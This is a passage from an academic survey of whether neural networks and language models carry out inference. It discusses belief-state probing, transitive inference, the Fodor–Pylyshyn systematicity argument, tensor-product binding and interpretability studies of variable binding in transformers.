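| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The rows for "0, 1" and "1, 0" give the same prediction for the next token but imply different predictions for later ones. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the token after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases even while their next-token predictions are the same.

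To look for belief states in a trained network, Shai and colleagues recorded its activations for every input sequence, calculated the ideal observer's belief for each, and used linear regression to predict the beliefs from the activations. Their main test was a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for Mess3 the points form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the network's 64-dimensional activations, even when they fitted it on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the regression put every point in the centre of the triangle.

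In another process, two random bits come before a third, which is 1 only if the first two differ. No two tokens are correlated, so a learner that recorded only how often pairs occur together would learn nothing from it. The network's states still reflected the 36 possible beliefs. Distances between its states matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). This representation was split across layers.

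Each belief follows by Bayes' rule from the previous belief and the new token, so these experiments measure accord more exactly than any of the family-tree experiments. But a network can represent the right belief at every step without deriving each belief from the previous one. In a transformer, later positions do not receive the activations after the final layer, so a belief represented there cannot cause the next one. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network carries out Bayesian updating.

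Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found evidence that attention heads carry out a version of Bayesian updating. The heads combine partial updates from earlier tokens in parallel, instead of revising one belief after each token. A form of Bayes' rule modified to fit what attention can do predicted the heads' attention patterns in detail. If this is right, the probabilities have a Bayesian explanation, but the steps that produce them are not those in the table above.

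### Whether the network uses these beliefs

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They altered the belief that a probe read from the network's activations and compared the network's prediction with the correct one for the altered belief. They used an ordinary regression, a ridge regression (which penalises large weights in the probe) and a method that searches directly for changes with the right effect.

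| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the prediction after altering it |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| direct search for effects | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary regression recovered the belief from the activations most accurately, but changing the activations along the directions it found had almost no effect on the network. Regression gives a direction in the activations a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. If activity barely varies along a direction, even a tiny covariance gets a large weight, whether or not the network uses that direction. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance, which limits the weight. It recovered the belief less accurately but found directions that the network uses.

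This is good evidence that something in the network's activations works as the belief should, but not that it is a belief about hidden states. Emneby and colleagues intervened after the last layer, where the only remaining step is the conversion to next-token probabilities. In Mess3, beliefs and next-token predictions also have nearly the same geometry, so they could have changed a prediction about the next token instead.

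Other groups have made similar changes in more complex settings. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the combined output of two interacting automata, each of which receives the other's output as input. The networks represented separate beliefs about the two automata, which linear probes read with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct one for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old belief with the new one gave intermediate predictions, which would be hard to explain if the network had memorised a list of beliefs and outputs. This kind of steering did not work for every process the researchers tried.

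*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a comparable result for Qwen3.5-9B, a language model whose only exposure to the hidden processes was in its input. Replacing the model's belief shifted its predictions towards what the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. Replacing the belief also shifted probe readings at other layers in the same direction. A state with one content thus led to states whose contents followed from it, which is closer to an inference than a match between activations and a formula is.

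It is harder to tell how much of this depends on learning how a process works. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a network on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states, and compared it with a control network that had seen the eight states equally often without learning how one leads to the next. The first network's R² was only about 0.08 higher. Once a passage has stayed in one state for long enough, a network can identify the state from the words alone, without having learned the transitions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) therefore also requires the states found in a network to predict transitions that the researchers did not use to find them.

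### Ranking items that never met

Anyone who learns that A is taller than B and B is taller than C can conclude that A is taller than C. *AutoHebb* (2026) describes how psychologists test this ability in people and animals. The items have a hidden order, and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs in training and is rewarded for choosing the higher item. It is then tested on all possible pairs. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) cites studies of this ability in rats and paper wasps, and a 2001 paper on transitive choices in a simple backpropagation network.

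A record of past wins is not enough to pass this test. If the order runs from A to E, A always wins in training and E always loses. B, C and D each win half of their comparisons, so their records give no reason to choose B over D.

A network can pass a test of transitive inference if its output is the difference between two learned values, one for each item. If it is trained to output 1 for neighbours, then v(A) − v(B) = 1 and v(B) − v(C) = 1, so v(A) − v(C) = 2. The network will rank A over C without being trained on that pair, and more strongly than it ranks A over B.

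But the network could also memorise each pair with a separate unit, and then it could not rank A against C. Suppose a linear network has both item units and pair units, and the pair units are c times as active. If its weights start at zero and it is trained only on A over B and B over C, backpropagation gives an output of 2/(1 + c²) for A over C. This is 2 without pair units, 1 if both kinds are equally active, and 0.2 if the pair units are three times as active. The 2026 theory is about this trade-off between generalising and memorising, and follows an earlier mathematical account of transitive inference by Lippl and colleagues.

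This explanation also shows why the network's success is a limited case of inference. If the relation were "is the mother of", the same network would output that A is the mother of C. Neighbouring pairs can't show whether a relation is transitive, so the network treats every relation as transitive. Its answer about height is correct, but because of how it combines its inputs, not because of what "taller" means. The network also stores what it learned from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" in its weights, rather than in two separate states that together cause a third.

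A transformer that receives the pairs in its input comes closer to holding the premises as internal states. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports that such networks learned transitive inference when their training included pairs of items that were not neighbours in the order, but not when it included only neighbours. With seven items, A to G, the networks trained on neighbours alone did better than chance on new pairs only if the pair included A or G, which they could answer correctly by memorising that A always wins and G always loses. Adding feed-forward layers to these attention-only networks did not help.

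*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) trained transformers on pairs up to a certain distance apart in branching chains of the form "A implies B", then tested them on more distant pairs. The networks' accuracy fell quickly as the number of branches increased when they answered directly, but stayed high when they wrote out intermediate steps.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network may predict well in all the usual cases without having learned the structure behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied models of street maps, games and logic puzzles. Each domain has a limited number of states, and fixed rules determine which moves lead from one state to another. On a street map, for example, the states could be intersections and the moves could be turns.

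They tested whether a model's continuations are consistent with these states. As *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) explains, a model should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and differently if they allow different futures. If two taxi routes end at the same corner, the same turns are possible from there. A model that allows a left turn after one route but not the other does not have a coherent map.

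Vafa and colleagues found that models could give good directions for taxi rides and still fail these tests. The directions became unreliable when a ride required a detour. One would expect this if the models had learned which turns usually follow which but had only partly learned how the streets connect, since someone who knew the map could work out a route around a closed street.

These tests require researchers to know the true structure, and Vafa and colleagues limited them to domains with finitely many states. Researchers must also decide how probable a continuation has to be to count as one the model allows. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises how much the results depend on such thresholds, and instead searches for sequences that make a model produce an invalid continuation. It also warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a model's picture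 of the world is sound, and cites work that found the Othello network's picture of the game to be fragmented.

The warning also applies to belief states. A probe for Mess3 reads a two-dimensional pattern from 64 dimensions and ignores the rest. It can therefore give the same result for two histories that lead to the same belief, even if the network represents them differently in ways that affect its later predictions. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the network's continuations after both histories, including rare continuations. Training does little to correct errors in continuations that rarely occur, so a network can reproduce the common regularities of its environment and still draw the wrong conclusion in an unusual situation, such as when a street is closed.

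## Inference that depends on form: the classical challenge and the connectionist replies

The small networks that learned family trees or the properties of plants could extend their knowledge to new cases that resembled old ones, but logical inference doesn't depend on resemblance. Someone who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and windy" can make the same inference with sentences about unrelated subjects, such as turtles or tax law. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their best-known argument against neural networks on this requirement of generality.

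### The argument from systematicity

The argument starts from the observation that mental abilities come in groups. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, a traveller with a phrase book can memorise one sentence without being able to produce any other. Fodor and Pylyshyn call abilities that come in such groups systematic, and they hold that inference is systematic too:

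1. A mind that can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q".
2. Shared structure explains this. Both premises are conjunctions, and a single process detaches a part from any conjunction.
3. A network can make one of these inferences without being able to make the other.
4. So being a network does not explain why minds can make both.

The first premise is a claim about psychology. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that nobody infers "John went to the store" from a sentence that names two or four people but fails to when it names three. They cite no experiments for this, and the only exception they allow is that some premises may be too long or complex for a person who can manage simpler ones. The four-card experiments complicate the claim, because people did much better when a rule of the same form was about something familiar. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that people have the general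 ability but cannot always use it, just as they often understand a difficult sentence better with pencil and paper. That reply would protect the premise but make it harder to test.

The second premise describes the tape machine, whose rule for "P and Q" works on any expression of that form. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the third with a network that has separate nodes for "P and Q and R", "P and Q" and "P". Nothing about the first node requires the network to have the second, or to connect it to "P". One could as easily build a network that simplifies conjunctions with three or five parts but not with two or four, or that simplifies only premises acquired on a particular day of the week.

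If an engineer included all the right connections, the engineer's choice would explain why the network is systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn want to know what explains systematicity in nature. Some philosophers have suggested evolution. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand 1991) considers an insect with just four thoughts: that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. Evolution could have given it a separate node for each. People have vastly more thoughts, which also differ from person to person, so evolution could only have given them a general system for producing thoughts. Training faces the same difficulty, since learners encounter only a tiny fraction of the conjunctions they could go on to understand.

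### Why "slower than" has to mean the same thing twice

Thoughts that share structure support an inference only if their parts keep the same meaning from one thought to the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn give the example of someone who learns that turtles are slower than rabbits and that rabbits are slower than Ferraris, and infers that turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises and the relation is transitive. If it meant "slower in water" in one premise and "slower on land" in the other, the inference would be invalid. For example, a Ferrari is slower than a turtle in water, and a turtle is slower than a rabbit on land, but a Ferrari is not slower than a rabbit on land.

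This is a potential problem for networks because their representations often vary with context. Smolensky had argued that a network's representation of coffee would differ between coffee in a can, coffee on a tree and a man with coffee, with only a family resemblance among the three versions. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a resemblance between two relations does not make the inference valid, even if both relations are transitive. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are both transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

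They are right about validity, but a representation can vary without its content changing. The word "slower" looks different in two people's handwriting but means the same thing. For the inference to work, later processing must treat the two states alike in the respects that matter for comparing speeds. If the differences between contexts affected the content, we would expect errors to build up over long chains of comparisons, and researchers could test a network for this.

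### The dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can be systematic. Networks can carry out any computation that a digital computer can, within the limits of their memory, so one could wire a network to run the tape machine. But they say the tape machine would then be the correct theory of how the system thinks, and the network would only implement it. Activity also spreads through connected elements in an ordinary computer, but nobody concludes that its programs work by spreading activation.

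People who defend networks as models of the mind therefore face a dilemma. If a network's states have no internal structure, the network does not explain systematicity. If the states do have structure and the network's processes respond to it, the network merely implements a classical machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider combining structured states with associative transitions, but they think association cannot respond to structure. They suggest that networks may still suit statistical inference, though they doubt that much of thinking consists of it.

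Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. The argument starts with networks that have one node for each thought, then extends its conclusion to networks in which each thought is a pattern over many units. These two cases cover every possible network, including those that implement a classical machine, so the argument would imply that even those networks cannot be systematic, which is false. Chalmers compares the argument to that of a scientist who proves that life could not have arisen on any planet and, when someone mentions the Earth, says that the proof applies only to the other planets, even though whatever exempts the Earth might exempt some of them too.

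Chalmers thinks the exemption comes from distributed representation. In a network that implements a tape machine, a concept isn't tied to particular units, because its symbol can appear on any square of the tape. Other networks can also represent a concept with different patterns, depending on its place in a larger thought.

This objection refutes the claim that only classical machines can be systematic. It is weaker against the conclusion that being a network does not explain systematicity, since a further feature of some networks may explain it. Lormand agrees that the original argument does not extend to distributed networks, but he still thinks that any plausible network model of the mind will turn out to have a language of thought, a system of mental symbols that have parts, as sentences do.

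Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, are willing to treat networks as implementations but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology, because facts about the hardware can rule out some theories of how people think. For example, one way to add two numbers is to keep moving 1 from the second to the first until the second is 0. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million steps. Most people can do the sum in less than a second, and on a common estimate, neurons have time for only about a hundred sequential steps in that period, so people can't be using this method.

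Even if a network merely implements a classical machine, that doesn't count against the claim that it makes inferences, either. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no doubt that classical machines make inferences, so if training produced a network with classical structure, its transitions would be inferences by their standard, whatever that meant for theories of the human mind.

### Binding by multiplication

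To represent "John loves Mary", a network has to record who loves whom. Adding a vector for John to a vector for Mary would not be enough, because the sum would be the same for "Mary loves John". Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solves this problem by first multiplying each vector by another vector for the role that the person plays. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, consists of every product of an element of the first with an element of the second. The sentence is then the sum of two tensor products:

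John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ beloved

Suppose that the vector for John is (1, 2), for Mary (3, 1), for the role of lover (0.6, 0.8) and for the role of beloved (0.8, −0.6). The sentence then requires four units:

| Unit | John ⊗ lover | Mary ⊗ beloved | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 3 × (−0.6) = −1.8 | −1 | 1.8 |
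| 3 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × (−0.6) = −0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

To find out who the lover is, one multiplies the sentence by the vector for that role:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same calculation on "Mary loves John" gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary. The calculation uses only weighted sums, so two ordinary units with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 can carry it out.

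The method works this simply because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Penn, in *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, notes that the parts can also be recovered if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the roles were (1, 0) for the lover and (0.6, 0.8) for the beloved, multiplying by the lover vector would give John plus 0.6 times Mary, or (2.8, 2.6). But multiplying by (1, −0.75) would still give exactly John, because that vector cancels the beloved role. According to Smolensky, a network can extract the parts exactly until the structure exceeds its capacity, after which accuracy declines gradually.

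A network can use the same method to infer P from "P and Q". If P is bound to the role of first conjunct and Q to the role of second conjunct, the weights 0.6 and 0.8 recover P. These weights are the same whatever P and Q represent, so the step also works for propositions that the network has never processed. The step therefore has the generality that Fodor and Pylyshyn's network of single nodes lacked. However, vectors with two elements allow only two independent roles, so this network would not reliably infer P from "P and Q and R" (or bind "loves" to a role of its own in the sentence about John and Mary). It would have one of the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, although more units would close it.

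Smolensky designed this scheme himself, so it shows what a network can do but not what training will produce. He also does not intend it as a way to build classical machines, which apply one rule after another to the parts of a sentence. He expects the network to process a sentence by satisfying many soft constraints at once, as in the networks of the 1980s.

### Transforming a sentence without taking it apart

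If a network had to extract the parts of a sentence before doing anything else with them, it would essentially work like a classical machine. Chalmers grants this in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, but describes experiments from 1990 in which a network worked on the whole sentence at once.

To turn sentences into vectors, he used Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, a network that compresses three vectors into a hidden layer the size of one of them and learns to reproduce all three from that layer. Because the compressed code is no larger than a single input, it can be used as an input when encoding a larger structure. "John loves Michael" needs one round of compression. "Michael is loved by John" needs three: one for "is" and "love" and one for "by" and "John", each with one slot left empty, and a third that combines the two resulting codes with "Michael".

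Chalmers then trained a second network to transform the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, a later paper, summarises his results. When the encoder had learned all the sentences, the second network made no errors on the sentences that Chalmers had left out of its own training. When the encoder had learned only a random sample, it had limited success encoding and decoding new sentences. The later paper attributes this limited success to how Chalmers represented individual words, and reports 100% generalisation with a different word representation.

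The passive follows from the active sentence, so the second network makes a valid inference on combinations of names and verbs that it was not trained to transform. But the perfect score depended on an encoder that had already seen every combination. The experiment also does not show that the second network ignores the parts of the sentence, because its hidden layer might separate "John" from "Michael" before the output layer puts them together in a new order.

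A network can learn to find the parts in such codes. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)* describes a network that learned to produce all the words of a compressed sentence at once. After training on 50 sentences, it got every word right in 81% of another 50. When it made an error, it usually replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb.

### Binding by timing

Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde proposed a different solution in 1993, in which units represent who did what by firing at the same time. Their network has one unit for each person, object and role. Active units fire in repeated cycles. If John gives Mary a book, the units for John and the giver fire together at one moment in each cycle, and the units for Mary and the recipient fire together at another.

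The network also has permanent connections from the role of recipient to the role of owner, and from the thing given to the thing owned. These represent the rule that whoever receives something then owns it. Activity passes along the connections with its timing unchanged:

| Moment in each cycle | Firing at first | Firing after the rule has applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John, giver | John, giver |
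| 2 | Mary, recipient | Mary, recipient, owner |
| 3 | book, thing given | book, thing given, thing owned |

The owner unit now fires in time with Mary, so the network represents that Mary owns the book. If John had given Susan a bicycle, the same connections would have made Susan the owner of the bicycle. Further connections could lead from owning something to being able to sell it, so one conclusion can serve as the premise for another. Only a few separate moments fit into a cycle, which limits how many things the network can distinguish at a time.

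Shastri and Ajjanagadde set up such rules by hand. Each rule covers any person and object but only one kind of event, so a network with the rule for giving would need separate connections to conclude that someone who buys a book owns it. Such a rule is less general than one for all sentences of the form "if P then Q", but most of what people know about giving and buying is also specific to those events.

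### Whether a part must be present to have effects

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. They argued that the parts of a classical expression are present whenever the whole is. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". In a tensor product, the vector for John need not be present. The four units in the example have the values 3, −1, 2 and 1, and no two of them, taken in order, give the pair (1, 2) that stands for John. A network could calculate that vector, but until then the vector does not exist and cannot cause anything. They concluded that the parts cannot explain why the network's transitions are systematic. As Chalmers reports their view, a representation can support processes that are sensitive to structure only if it joins together explicit tokens of its parts.

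The arithmetic gives them some support. The same four values are also the sum of (3, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) and (−1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), so the numbers alone do not determine the state's parts. In the written sentence "John loves Mary", by contrast, anyone can see where each word begins and ends.

But the rest of the network can determine which parts of the sum affect later processing. If later units have the weights 0.6 and 0.8, they respond to whoever fills the role of lover. Replacing John with Susan in that role changes their activity to the vector for Susan, whoever the beloved is. The part therefore has an effect, much as the northward component of a wind can push a ship north although only one wind is blowing. The Othello network provides a trained example. Adding one direction to its activations flipped a single disc and changed the predicted moves to match.

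This answer makes it harder to deny that such a network is classical. Lormand argues that, on careful analysis, tensor products have syntactic parts, and he counts them as a new kind of language of thought. If a part must be a separate physical object, like a word on paper, Smolensky's network is not classical, but it still seems to explain how one process can handle every sentence of the same form. If components of a vector count as parts, the network explains this in roughly the way Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed. Both sides can therefore agree on what the network does, and they disagree largely about what counts as a part.

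### Gaps in classical machines

Kenneth Aizawa has argued that classical machines do not guarantee systematicity either. A machine could have symbols with parts and rules for combining them, but its grammar might allow only "John" before "loves" and only "Mary" after it. It could then represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Similarly, a tape machine could have a rule for detaching P from conjunctions of three parts but no rule for conjunctions of two.

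A defender of the classical view can add the assumption that minds have a more general grammar and more general rules, but Fodor and Pylyshyn did not let connectionists simply add the assumption that minds have all the right nodes. Aizawa holds both sides to the standard that an explanation must not depend on an extra assumption chosen to fit the facts. For example, Ptolemy's theory needed such an assumption to keep Venus close to the Sun in the sky, whereas in Copernicus's theory this follows from Venus having a smaller orbit than the Earth. Aizawa thinks neither classical nor connectionist theories explain systematicity by this standard.

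Fodor and Pylyshyn sometimes make a weaker claim, that a classical theory would need special provisions to allow for gaps. This is plausible, because one rule for all conjunctions is simpler than separate rules for conjunctions of different lengths. But a network that uses one set of weights for every filler of a role would also need special provisions to allow for gaps. Aizawa's point shifts attention from what an architecture permits to how a particular system came to have general rules. In a trained network, this depends on whether training favours one general process over many special ones.

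### One process or many

The philosopher Martin Davies argued in the early 1990s that inferring by form requires a common causal process. Suppose two devices each take the same twenty conjunctions as input and give the first conjunct of each as output. One has a separate mechanism for each conjunction, and the other has a single mechanism for all twenty. Their outputs are identical, but only the second device draws its conclusions because of the premises' form. Damage would reveal the difference, because damaging one of the separate mechanisms would remove one inference, while damaging the common mechanism would affect all twenty.

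Davies then argues that for a common mechanism to respond to the twenty inputs, they must share a physical property that corresponds to what their contents have in common. He counts such a property as syntax. Since he also thinks that full-fledged thinkers must draw some inferences by form, he concludes that they must have a language of thought. If scientists found no such structure in the human brain, this would threaten the ordinary view that people are thinkers.

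This argument's claim about common processes does not depend on the view that all thinkers have them. Smolensky's network appears to meet Davies's requirement even though it does not represent the parts of a conjunction on separate units. The same weights recover the first conjunct from every conjunction, and all the conjunctions have a component along the same role vector.

Other philosophers make systematicity part of what it is to have thoughts. They would say that a creature thinks that John loves Mary only if it could also think that Mary loves John. Lormand replies that this only renames the problem. He uses "pseudothought" for a state that is like a thought but lacks the right relations to other states. The definition would still leave unexplained why people regularly have thoughts and never have mere pseudothoughts.

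Nicholas Shea distinguishes content-specific transitions from those that work for any content, and he makes neither kind a condition of thought. A content-specific transition is a good one only because of what its particular states represent. Examples are a direct link from rain to wet streets and the steps by which a basic image classifier gets from edges to shapes to dogs. The step from "P and Q" to "P" is of the other kind, since it works whatever the two sentences are about. Shea thinks that human reasoning combines both kinds, and that artificial networks can too if they have additional components, such as a memory that stores and retrieves episodes in the same way whatever they contain.

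Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would call no content-specific transition an inference, while Kornblith could count those that depend on what the states represent. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's rule for giving is partly general, since it applies to any giver, recipient and gift, but only to giving. So it may be better to ask which contents a transition can apply to than whether it is general.

### A network trained on natural deduction

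In *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems*, Bechtel tested how well an ordinary network could learn to build logical proofs. In one problem, the network is given the premises "A or B", "if B then C" and "not A", and must prove "C or D". It should first derive B, then C, then "C or D".

The network has 104 input units in eight groups of 13, which hold the desired conclusion, the premises and the lines completed so far. Each group has units for the letters A to D in two places, a negation sign for each place, and "and", "or" and "if … then". The input passes through 20 hidden units to 13 output units, which give the next line. After each attempt, the correct line is added to the input, even if the network got it wrong.

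Bechtel used 14 patterns of proof, with the first three premises in three different orders and the letters in all 24 arrangements. He varied the order because John Nolt had shown that simple rules about the position of the premises would have been enough in an earlier version. This gave 1,008 proofs, 756 for training and 252 for testing. After 500 passes the network had mastered the training set. He trained a version with 40 hidden units on a larger set that also included negated letters.

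| Test | Correct steps | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| New arrangements of letters | 767 of 936 | 81.9% |
| With negated letters, after training on the same arrangements with different negations | all | 100% |
| With negated letters, in entirely new arrangements | 2,112 of 2,496 | 84.6% |
| New patterns of proof | 198 of 252 | 78.6% |

These scores are for single steps. If errors were independent, a network that got 81.9% of steps right would complete a five-step proof without help only about 37% of the time. But Bechtel counted a letter as correct only if its unit was above 0.5 and all its competitors were below 0.5. Taking the most active unit as the answer would raise the first score to 90.5%. The network also did well on new patterns of proof, though these combined the same kinds of step as the old ones.

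Bechtel thinks such networks offer a way out of the dilemma. The lines of the proof are symbols with classical structure, but they are outside the system that does the reasoning, like figures on paper in long multiplication. The network only has to recognise patterns in the symbols and add the next line. On this view, systematicity belongs to language and logic, and people become systematic by learning to use them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that animals without language are systematic too. They would expect an animal that can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle to be able to learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. If they are right, external symbols cannot fully explain systematicity.

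It is also doubtful that Bechtel's network learned the rules as general rules. Its mistakes often recurred in problems that needed the same kind of step. Bechtel takes this as a sign that the network is sensitive to logical form but learned some incorrect generalisations. In two of the test arrangements, the first step of four similar patterns should have been D. The network got this step wrong in 14 of 24 proofs, but never in the eight that had the premises in one particular order. It could thus draw a conclusion from premises in that order but often failed to draw it from the same premises in another. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted this kind of gap for networks. The gap also suggests that, by Davies's standard, the network has several processes that each cover part of a rule.

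Bechtel himself doubts that the network could handle a fifth letter, even with extra units to represent it. Training would not have adjusted those units' weights to fit the rules. The network also has separate weights for each line of the proof, so what it learns about "A" in the first premise need not carry over to "A" in the second. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so training is more likely to produce one process that works wherever a premise appears.

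## Variables and rules found inside trained networks

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that standard networks cannot extend a rule such as "the output equals the input" to items that their training did not cover. Suppose a network with one unit per digit learns to copy binary numbers that all end in 0. Its last output unit never had to turn on during training, so the network will probably copy 1011 as 1010. A rule with a variable, "for any x, output x", applies to every number, including those that end in 1.

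Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a network can become more systematic through practice. Their method, meta-learning, trains a network on many small problems, each with its own examples and test questions. One problem might show that "dax" stands for a red dot, "wif" for a green dot and "dax fep" for three red dots, and then ask for "wif fep". Griffiths, Lake and colleagues write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that such networks capture the variety of people's answers, including departures from strict rules, better than purely symbolic models do. One objection is that symbolic rules generated the practice problems, so the result does not show that ordinary training would have the same effect. Griffiths and colleagues accept that new architectures alone have not made networks systematic, even with perfectly systematic training data. The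 network's answers also do not show whether a single process inside it produces them all.

### Following a chain of assignments

To watch such a process develop, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on short computer programs. A shortened example is:

b = 8
d = 3
q = b
f = d
z = q
What is z?

The answer is 8, because z equals q, q equals b and b equals 8. Each step is a valid inference that would also hold for other letters and another number. The real programs had chains of up to four assignments and 16 assignments in total, many of them irrelevant to the question.

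The network first learned only that the answer was a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then relied mainly on a shortcut, giving the number on the first line. This raised its accuracy to 56%, because long chains tended to begin early in the program. Much later in training, its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

To find out how the trained network reached its answers, Wu and colleagues ran each program a second time with a different starting number, for example 5 instead of 8, and copied single activations from the second run into the first. If the network now answered 5, the copied activation was carrying the number. Tracing the number this way showed that attention heads in layers 6 and 7 moved it from "b = 8" to the b in "q = b". Heads in layers 7 to 9 moved it further along the chain, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the position where the network gives its answer. One head in layer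 8 took part in both the second and the third move, which makes it a small example of the common mechanism that Davies requires for inferring by form.

The network also encoded variable names and numbers separately. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the activations that encoded the number on a line of a program and 26 that encoded the variable's name. Swapping the activations along only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, compared with 87% for only the name directions.

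The mechanism worked for contents missing from the training data. When Wu and colleagues left out 10% of the combinations of letter and digit, a network trained on the rest was about as accurate as the original. The original network could also handle chains of up to 13 assignments, although it was trained on chains of at most four. The circuit they traced can't fully explain this, because it moves the number roughly one assignment per layer, and 12 layers are too few for the longest chains. The network presumably has some way to move the number faster.

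The network kept the shortcut after it learned the general mechanism. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers still moved the number straight to the end of the program. This shortcut was tied to the length of the training programs. If a program had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on the first line, but the network was still mostly right when it was on a later line. The same network therefore uses a general process for some problems and a narrow one for others, a difference that was not visible in its near-perfect test score.

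### Turning words into variables and back

A language model has learned from ordinary text, which gives it less reason to develop a mechanism for one particular puzzle. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama3-70B, using patterns that Marcus had earlier used to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. The model sees two complete examples and has to finish a third:

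dog lamp dog
sky tree sky
pen cup …

Suppose a model sees the examples "lamp dog lamp" and "tree sky tree", then has to complete "pen cup". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "pen". If the examples had been "lamp dog dog" and "tree sky sky", the pattern would have been ABB and the answer "cup". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on knowing which words usually go together. It was right 95% of the time.

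They found three groups of attention heads that solve the problem in order:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the second "dog" attend to the first "dog". They mainly bring back its position in the example and not the word itself, which marks the second "dog" as an instance of the variable A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each complete example. Both are marked A, so these heads predict that A comes next.
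3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that fills A in the unfinished example and output "pen".

The main evidence is an intervention that uses a second prompt: "lamp dog dog", "tree sky sky", "cup pen". The complete examples end in the same words as before, but "dog" and "sky" now fill the variable B. The correct answer is still "pen", which is now the second word of the unfinished example. Yang and colleagues copied the outputs of the first group of heads at "dog" and "sky" from this prompt into the original one. If those outputs represent the variable, the model should now treat the original examples as ABB and answer "cup". The intervention pushed the model towards "cup". Because "cup" is not the correct answer to either prompt, the intervention cannot simply have copied an answer from the second prompt.

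The model also needs these heads. As Yang and colleagues switched off more of the heads in any one group, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers did this only when almost all of them were off. But the variables were not completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular words.

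### What kind of training produces a rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns to see what makes such mechanisms develop. They calculated the average difference between a network's activations for ABA and ABB at the third word, then added or subtracted it while the network processed a new problem. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gave the other rule's answer.

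| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different problems | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different problems | 100% |
| 50 different tokens | 0% |
| 100 different tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens | close to 100% |
| any token can be A or B | 98% |
| each token is always A or always B | near 0% |

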